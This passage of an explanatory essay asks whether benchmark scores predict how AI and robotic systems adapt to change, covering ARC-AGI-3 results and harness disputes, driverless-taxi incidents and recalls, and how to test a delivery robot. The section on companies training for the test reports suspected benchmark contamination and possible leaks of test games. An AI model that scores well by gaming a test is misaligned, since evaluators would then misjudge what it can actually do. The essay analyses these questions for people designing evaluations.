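Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this method to dozens of openly available language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and the first three together for about 97%. The benchmarks were written tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the result doesn't directly cover pictures or adaptation.

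Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, bases its Capabilities Index on a formula that psychologists use for exam questions. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a picture test has a difficulty of 0, an adaptation test has a difficulty of 6, and both have a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 3 scores 95% on the picture test and 5% on the adaptation test. A model with a capability of 5 scores 99% and 27%. Both scores depend on the same ability, but the picture score rises by only 4 percentage points while the adaptation score rises by 22.

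Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes a second factor, smaller than the general one, that separates models that are good at long tasks from models that are good at vision and mathematics. It is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which were strongest on the long tasks. Skill at seeing and skill at acting were therefore partly separate, even though a single factor explained most of the variation in scores.

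The general factor is also least useful for choosing among the best models. In the earlier example, recognition and adaptation scores correlated at 0.8 because the general part they shared had a variance of 4 and the part specific to each had a variance of 1. If a buyer considers only leading models, whose general ability differs much less, the variance of the general part might be 0.25. The correlation would then be 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the tests are the same.

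### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented case for checking whether perception scores and adaptation scores rise together. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It has 135 small games, 25 of them public. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys to press or cells to click. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine new mechanics with those from earlier levels.

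The score for a level compares the number of actions a model needed with the number that a typical successful person needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the person took 10 actions on a level and the model took 100, the model scores 1% for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. In practice, the foundation stops a model after it has taken five times as many actions as the person, which would score 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that completes the first three in as many actions as the person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

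The count includes every action the model takes to find out how the game works, but none of its reasoning. It therefore resembles the regret of the robots at the rehung door, which increases with each failed push but not with thinking. The count also doesn't measure financial cost. Running one of the best models cost about $340 a game, while human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

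ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI systems. The human score means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How the first models failed

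Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models the foundation listed at launch, with 0.50%. Two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 of their attempts.

Most often, a model saw what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Breakout or Tetris, and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

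A model could also complete a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. An observer who saw only that level would have concluded that the model understood the game. The model carried the assumption into the second level, which required pushing objects, and never recovered.

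AI systems did much of this analysis by comparing the models' reasoning with a written solution, and a person then checked the findings. The traces for GPT-5.5 came from a special mode that prompted it to explain itself. But the general pattern matches the terminal tests with AGNI, in which a weaker model noticed a hidden change as often as a stronger one but diagnosed it less often.

Another early result supports the view that seeing the grid wasn't the difficulty. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, which are software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The researchers built the harnesses using three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with and without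 the harness.

The same model could evidently read the first game's frames well enough to win. The foundation also treats the two results as proof that hand-built strategies don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones. That is less certain, because the game with the 97.1% score isn't one of the three it says the researchers targeted. The harness may have suited some games better than others.

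### From 7.8% to 100% in four months

Scores then rose very fast. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for managing a model's memory. ARC-AGI-2 is an older ARC Prize test in which a model sees a few pairs of still grids, infers the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid.

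| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 94.2% | – | 99.1% |
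| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't include the harness used for each figure. But Faisal reports that Fable 5.2's 81.2% was the highest score with the standard harness, so the same model's 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% must come from the other harness.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Part of the explanation is in its notes, where it recorded the state of a game in a compact code it had devised, such as a list of which coloured parts to extend or retract and in what order. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Models from the spring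 had not made this step from local effects to a general rule.

### The dispute about memory

The gap between the last two columns comes from software alone. OpenAI complained in July that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

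OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises older material. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect with GPT-6 Astra. Using the adapter with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning with the standard harness.

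Memory may also explain why Astra, with the standard harness, scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. Without private reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that leaving out company-specific settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize still holds that a future general AI should be able to win with the plain interface, but it now publishes results with and without those settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%.

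Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Someone studying what a model can do with minimal help should use the standard harness. The building manager will deploy the whole robot, including its software, so they should want the score for that combination.

A model's adaptation score depends on the harness, so there is no single adaptation score for a perception score to predict. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapter. A harness that keeps earlier reasoning should make much less difference on a picture test with separate questions.

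A further problem is that harnesses built for these particular games can raise scores sharply. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes one that its makers deliberately filled with human knowledge of the public games. It scored 95.3% in April, when no leading model could reach 1% unaided. A general-purpose agent harness with memory and the ability to run code scored 5.2% in May. By the autumn, general tools were enough for a high score. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, report 99.95% for Opus 5 with their own harness, compared with an official score of 30.2%.

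### A still test that hardly moved

ARC-AGI-2 is an open-loop test with fixed pictures and known answers, like a perception benchmark, but it isn't one because its puzzles also require reasoning. It comes from the same organisation as the games and uses similar coloured grids, so if any fixed test should predict success in the games, this one should. A test of recognition alone has less in common with them.

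ARC-AGI-2, which uses still puzzles, works well as a rough filter for ruling out releases that do poorly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists both scores for 19 releases, and the rank correlation between them is 0.89. None of the eight releases below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored much above 10% on ARC-AGI-3.

Among the other eleven, scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games run from 2.6% to 100%. The six models in the table with results from the standard harness are within 5.4 points of one another on the still puzzles but span 73 points on the games. The correlation for those six is about 0.6, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.95. Seven releases with results on the games tie at 98.5% on the even older ARC-AGI-1, so it can't predict the differences in their game scores, which range from 35% to 100%.

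From GPT-5.6 Sol to Fable 5.2, the score on the still puzzles rose by 1.3 points and the score on the games rose by 73. This difference doesn't establish that the tests measure separate abilities, because one ability can produce such a pattern if one test is much harder than the other, as the example with Epoch's formula showed.

As a rough check, the formula implies that if both tests had the same slope, a gain in ability large enough to lift a model from 7.8% to 81.2% on the games would have lifted it from 92.5% to 99.8% on the still puzzles. Fable 5.2 reached only 93.8%. Either the games respond far more steeply to general ability, or a few faulty puzzles keep every model below 100% on ARC-AGI-2, or something improved that matters mainly for the games. The failures of the spring and the effect of memory make the last explanation plausible, but the scores aren't enough to tell which is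 right.

Zvi writes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable on Epoch's index of general ability, but the two differ by 11 points on the games with the standard harness. This is only weak evidence of a separate ability, because ARC Prize runs each test once instead of averaging over repeated runs.

These correlations also can't show that better vision caused the rise. OpenAI notes that the models receive each frame of a game as text, so they don't have to interpret a camera image. A model could play every game perfectly and still miscount the coffee mugs in *Humanity's First Exam*. That exam came out in the same month as the last scores in the table, and even the best models answered it inconsistently. So the leading models of late 2026 can be nearly perfect at learning the rules of an unfamiliar game and still be unreliable at reading a simple picture. People who distrust perception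 scores usually worry about the opposite, that a model will perceive well but adapt poorly.

### When companies train for the test

A correlation that held for last year's models can also fail because companies have changed what they train on. The foundation believes this happened to its own earlier tests. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the solutions. While solving a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbers for the colours, although nobody had told it the code. The foundation took this as a sign that such puzzles were well represented in its training.

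Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's score on that benchmark jumped to 30.2%, which ARC Prize credited to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

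Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what Anthropic used. Opus 5 also tied on Witness with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, 30 points below Opus 5. A buyer who relied on ARC-AGI-2's still puzzles would have expected Opus 5 to win clearly.

Changes to the test can also affect the trend. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 1.5% and links to a revised standard prompt, which explicitly invites models to carry information forward from move to move. Part of the rise since March may come from the new wording, though it could hardly explain a rise to 81%.

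Leaks are another possibility, because the foundation has to send its 55 semi-private games to the companies' servers. It requires the companies not to keep the data, and it watches for a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of a leak. This check is hard to interpret because the April paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

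The annual competition avoids this problem because entrants' programs run offline on games that no company has seen. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%. But the developers knew what sort of game to expect and built specialized programs for it.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% meaningful progress but not proof of general intelligence. It said the games are tightly bounded, have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. A delivery robot would face several difficulties that the games exclude by design.

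A robot's sensors are noisy. Its camera may show glare where a door handle should be, whereas a model playing a grid game always receives the correct colour for each cell, out of 16 possible colours. If the robot pulls the handle and nothing happens, the door may be locked or the robot's grip may have slipped, and it may have to try several times to tell which. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a model can often tell which explanation is right with a single move.

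The grid in these games also stays the same until the model acts. The foundation chose this format to test reasoning rather than reflexes, so a model can spend minutes on one move without losing a point. A robot that stopped for that long in front of a closing lift would miss it, and a person walking towards the robot would have to step aside.

Mistakes also have few consequences in these games. Some games have a key that undoes the last action, and the human testers could restart a level whenever they liked. Experimenting therefore works very well, and the score rewards models that do it in few actions. Experimenting can be dangerous in a physical environment, but the score would count a harmless mistake and a damaging one as one action each.

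Finally, the rules of a game don't drift. New levels add mechanics that a model has to notice, but a key doesn't start doing the opposite of what it did before. *AdaExploreBench* tests models on rules that do drift, and it ranks them differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 35% on ARC-AGI-3, did better with drifting rules than GPT-6 Sol, a model from the family that had reached 99.9% on the games.

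The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, probably won't cover these difficulties, such as recognizing when a delivery robot should stop trying the door. According to Faisal, it will appear in early 2027 and will test whether models can come up with genuinely new ideas, which a delivery robot seldom needs.

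## What the record of driverless cars shows

Driverless taxis have the longest public operating record of any perception-driven machine, so they offer the best real-world test of step 4, the inference that a system that succeeds in tests can operate without a human watching who could step in. Their mistakes can also be irreversible when they hit somebody, whereas a player in a grid game can often undo a bad move.

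### Where the cars may drive and who can help them

A car's operational design domain is the stated range of places and conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself, which can include streets, speeds, weather and times of day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to certify that it has tested them for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain. The domain can grow later. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a new safety plan that lets Waymo, a sister company of Google, carry passengers in more of the state and in a new type of vehicle.

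Any claim that a car can drive itself therefore applies only to particular streets in particular weather. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the sunny south of the United States. Tesla serves riders only in Texas and Florida, and Waymo's northernmost service is in Denver.

"Driverless" usually means that nobody is in the driver's seat, although remote assistants may be on call. A remote assistant responds to requests from the car over a network, which works only if the software detects that it needs help and the car can safely wait for a response. An operator in the driver's seat can brake at once. A car with no human help would have to handle every situation itself.

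In a new city, Waymo first puts a specialist behind the wheel, then gives employees rides without one, and finally opens those rides to the public. By late 2026, its service had reached 15 metropolitan areas, with about 4,000 cars and 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026), an article on a German investors' website. Tesla offered driverless rides in eight cities and still had safety drivers in San Francisco.

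### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a dry road with street lighting and a car controlled by software, with an operator in the driver's seat.

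The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. But it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs roughly 40 metres to stop on a dry road.

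*Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains why early detection helped so little. The software kept changing its label for Herzberg, and each change reset the tracking. A tracker works out where an object is heading by comparing its positions at different times, and after each reset it had no earlier positions to compare with the new one. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to swerve round what it had classified as a stationary obstacle. Moments later it relabelled her as a moving bicycle and dropped the plan.

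Uber's system identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 metres from the pedestrian. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system hadn't predicted that she would cross, because she wasn't at a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the automatic emergency braking and steering, which its developers knew to be erratic, so braking or steering in an emergency depended on the operator. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

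Part of this failure was a wrong label, which a detection benchmark would count as an error. But the benchmark wouldn't have scored the lost tracking history, the assumption about where people cross or the disabled emergency braking. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unexpected situation, because Uber's engineers already knew what it had to detect.

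### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before that car hit her, according to the summary of an investigation in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Cruise commissioned the investigation, and the engineering firm Exponent did the technical part. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, later used the investigation for his own analysis.

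After the taxi hit the woman, its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The taxi therefore pulled over towards the outermost lane, when it should have made an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led the taxi to pull over. The software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was.

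Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor scrape, so the policy might have worked if the software had estimated the situation correctly. In terms of the observation loop, recognition failed on a state that the car's own collision had created. The system could get full marks on a benchmark of recorded street scenes for everything it detected before the impact, without being tested on whether it could detect a person under the car.

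The aftermath also affects how far outsiders can trust an operating record. Cruise says the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits partly on the grounds that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Cruise later stopped operating.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on.

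A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars are driving, and ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about 13 arrive every minute and the assistants keep up. Now suppose that a power cut makes each moving car send a request every 20 minutes. At first 40 arrive every minute, and the queue grows. It levels off only when the number of waiting cars B satisfies

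(800 − B) / 20 = 20

This gives B = 400, so half the fleet is stationary and each request goes unanswered for 20 minutes. The same fleet would have shown no sign of this weakness on an ordinary day.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, adds figures from public records and hearings. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, people had to clear about 60 of them from the roads, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

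The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually recognise a dark signal and act on it. But their rule for asking for help, which Waymo set up when its fleet was smaller, failed. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some cars were blocking others. He points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the assistance handles each car independently.

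Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, which a camera at one junction may not show, so that the cars could cross junctions with less hesitation. This did not help with every kind of disruption. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

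### Cars that detected the danger and drove on

American companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix them through a recall, even if the fix is only a software update. Waymo's recall reports are unusually useful here because they often distinguish what the software detected from what the car did.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on too early. Report 26E026 (2026) describes an empty car that encountered a flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026. Report 26E035 (2026) covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones.

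| Event | What the software detected | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | enough to make the cars stop or begin to stop | drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | water that might be too deep to cross | slowed down and drove in |
| Six freeway ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | did not recognise the closure signs | drove past them into construction zones |
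| Seven cars on Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | missed the construction zone, or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | drove between the cones into closed lanes |

The flood case is the clearest failure of step 2, because the software had detected the danger but responded badly to an uncertain reading. If being swept away is 1,000 times as bad as stopping, a car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 1 in 1,000. Better vision would reduce needless stops at puddles, but this car already had enough information to justify stopping.

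In Phoenix, by contrast, better recognition of signs could have prevented the mistake. The record therefore suggests that recognition is still a problem, but not the only one. Recall reports show that a car can detect a hazard correctly and still drive into it. They list only failures, however, so they don't show how often cars recognised a closure and obeyed it.

### Waymo's crash figures

The evidence in Waymo's favour is much larger than these few events. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The last two columns below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

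| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Although there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction is probably between about 85% and 99%, if the human figure is right. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%. A car that often failed to detect people could hardly achieve this, so the record is strong evidence that Waymo's recognition works on the streets where it operates.

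The human figure comes from police crash reports and state estimates of the distance people drive. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For example, suppose that people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is

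0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8

Waymo also raises the human injury rate, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The other two human figures aren't adjusted this way, which may make people look safer than they are.

Other differences are harder to remove. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night, and it includes almost no driving in snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so a sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with this average shows how they change safety on today's roads. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars use only pre-mapped urban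 roads and that the data support limited conclusions about catastrophic crashes.

The biggest limitation of these crash rates as a measure of adaptation is that they count an event only if somebody is hurt or an airbag opens. They exclude the freeway incursions, which caused no collisions, and any case where a car blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without either result. A fleet could therefore have an excellent crash rate and still respond badly to closures, floods and power cuts. Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but its record is harder to judge because most of the fleet is very new. The number of its cars registered in Texas rose from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November.

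### Who does the adapting

Each of these events led to a change, usually made by an engineer or a manager. On the day the flooded road showed that Waymo's cars might drive into deep water, the company used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when they could drive. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall report in May. It took 79 days from the first incident at a closed ramp in Phoenix, on 11 April, for every driverless car to get the new software. The quick responses mostly kept cars away from the problem, and making them able to handle it took much longer.

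People also do a lot of adapting before anything goes wrong. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers. The company has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. Cities adapt too. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events, and that police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support.

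This evidence supports the argument that the organisation adapts more than the car, much as the technician handled the rehung door by reading the delivery robot's log in the evening and adding a rule. Even the thousands of successful crossings at dark signals relied on a response that Waymo had prepared in advance, so in Chollet's terms the situation wasn't new to the developers, even if it was new to a particular car.

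City driving constantly produces combinations of people, vehicles and obstacles that nobody has seen before, and driverless cars must adjust their speed and path without waiting for an update. Their low crash rate shows that they usually do this well, but not how much they adapt, because a car with a broad enough driving policy might handle all these situations without discovering any hidden change in its environment.

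A defender of the industry can also reply that it doesn't matter who supplies the adjustment as long as the car operates safely. A pedestrian is equally safe whether the car worked out the right response or an engineer programmed it the week before. With central updates, one correction can reach thousands of cars, and engineers can test it first. A car that rewrote its own rules on the road might make them worse, as Tent did with house numbers. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

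This reply is convincing as long as the corrections work and arrive in time, but some haven't worked. Waymo resumed freeway driving in June 2026 with software meant to recognise construction zones better. In November the California DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", after three had entered a closed construction area and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing the traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo stopped freeway service across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company also issued another recall for closed lanes, although it had no remedy yet.

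The school-bus update has a similar history. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had been adequate, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said every car had it. Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If so, the organisation did eventually adapt, but it took several months to recover.

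Shared software also spreads mistakes. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day in May. A fleet could in principle warn the second car as soon as the first makes a mistake, but only if the system detects the mistake while it is happening.

Remote assistance has a similar limit, because it depends on spare capacity when many cars need help at once. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that, after the power cut, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for such emergencies.

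Waymo's 271 million miles therefore show only that its cars, within the chosen domain and with support from remote assistants and engineers, can operate without a driver on board and injure far fewer people than human drivers do. They don't show how the cars would perform alone, because the crash rates don't separate miles driven without any help from miles on which an assistant answered a question. For a delivery robot with a similar record, the building manager would need to know how often it had called for help and what it did when nobody answered.

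## What evidence would establish competence without supervision

The maker of a delivery robot might tell the building manager that it "operates autonomously in changing environments". No trial could prove this false, because it leaves open which changes the robot can handle, how often it may fail and whether anybody may help it. A testable claim has to settle six points:

| Part of the claim | Delivery robot |
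|---|---|
| System and version | this model of robot with software release 4.2, including its maps and stored notes |
| Environments | floors 1 to 6 of this building, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Changes | locked or rehung doors, moved furniture, wet floors and closed lifts, all unannounced |
| Help allowed | none until staff arrive in the morning |
| Failure rate | after such a change, fewer than 5% of parcels undelivered, and damage or a blocked exit on fewer than 1% of trips |
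| Period | six months, or until the next software update |

The claim needs one failure rate for nuisances, such as a parcel returned to the mail room, and another for failures that could kill people, such as a robot stuck in front of a fire exit. The version it names has to include the harness, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. The claim also needs an end date. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends retesting AI agents at intervals, because their reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions change from those of the original test.

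### A test with hidden changes

People who didn't build the robot should choose the changes, and the developers shouldn't learn what they are until the trials end. Otherwise the robot might succeed by using a response the developers had prepared. The testers could start from the caretakers' log of the past year's changes in the building and add some of their own. As in AGNI's tests, they should check that each delivery is still possible, except in a few trials where they deliberately make it impossible, to test whether the robot gives up safely.

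The robot then makes its deliveries in a closed loop, with no labels, hints or resets. A dropped parcel stays on the floor, and a door that locks behind the robot stays locked. Some mistakes have to be irreversible, because a robot that can always try again may do well by experimenting recklessly. Testers can replace people with dummies and put a net below the stairs, but still score a collision or a fall as final. The robot can't call the testers for help. They need an emergency stop, and each use of it counts as a harmful failure.

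Every run with a change in the environment needs a matched run on the same route without the change. If the robot delivers 88% of parcels after a change, the change may have lowered the rate by 2 percentage points or by 11, depending on whether the robot delivers 90% or 99% without the change. Jena and colleagues apply a similar rule to robots that predict what they will see. To show that prediction helped, an evaluation must also report how a robot without prediction performs on the same tasks.

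Half of the pairs should begin with the changed run so that practice on the route favours neither condition. Testers restore the robot's memory between runs but never during one. Each run should include several deliveries so that the robot has a chance to use what it has learned.

### What to record

The delivery rate alone would hide much of what the manager needs to know. The testers should record:

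- The adaptation gap between the matched runs and the changed ones.
- The recovery time, in deliveries. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also asks for the time a system takes to detect a failure, which would separate a robot that doesn't notice a problem from one that can't solve it.
- Every request for help, and what the robot did while nobody answered.
- All harm during recovery, with the severity of each incident.
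- How often the robot stopped when it couldn't deliver safely, and how often it stopped when it could have delivered.

Without the last figure, a robot that never left the mail room would get a perfect score for stopping. Suppose two robots each deliver 292 of 300 parcels after a change and have the same adaptation gap. The first brings back the eight undelivered parcels. The second brings back four and blocks a fire exit on the remaining four trips. Both might meet the delivery target, but the second exceeds the 1% limit on harm because it blocks an exit on four of 300 trips.

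### Predicting one's own failures

A robot can stop in time only if something in its software estimates how likely it is to fail. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception*, built such a system for a wheeled robot that judges distance by comparing the images from two cameras. Plain surfaces and reflections can fool this method, so the robot may drive into a wall or stop for an obstacle that isn't there. Their system works in four stages:

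1. A neural network marks the parts of the image where the distance estimate is probably wrong. It learned this from earlier drives on which a depth camera supplied the true distances.
2. Two more networks use those parts of the image to predict whether the robot will fail, and whether a person could rescue it.
3. The software updates its estimate of the chance of failure on that stretch of the route.
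4. The planner chooses the route with the lowest expected time, including time lost to failures.

The third stage uses log odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of failure:

L(new) = L(old) + L(image) − L(initial)

Suppose the robot starts with a 1% estimate for a short corridor that has a glass wall. If the networks give a 10% chance of failure on each of two trips, the estimate rises to 10% after the first trip and 55% after the second. The corridor takes 60 seconds, a failure costs 300 seconds, and a longer route takes 100 seconds with a 1% chance of failure. The expected times are:

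- Short corridor at first: 60 + 0.01 × 300 = 63 seconds
- Short corridor after one trip: 60 + 0.10 × 300 = 90 seconds
- Short corridor after two trips: 60 + 0.55 × 300 = 225 seconds
- Longer route: 100 + 0.01 × 300 = 103 seconds

The robot switches to the longer route after two trips, without hitting the glass. It can use the same comparison to decide when to stop. If bringing the parcel back is as bad as a 200-second delay, the robot should do that whenever every route has a higher expected loss. Near a staircase, where a fall might be as bad as a 100,000-second delay, even a 1% risk of falling would be enough reason to turn back.

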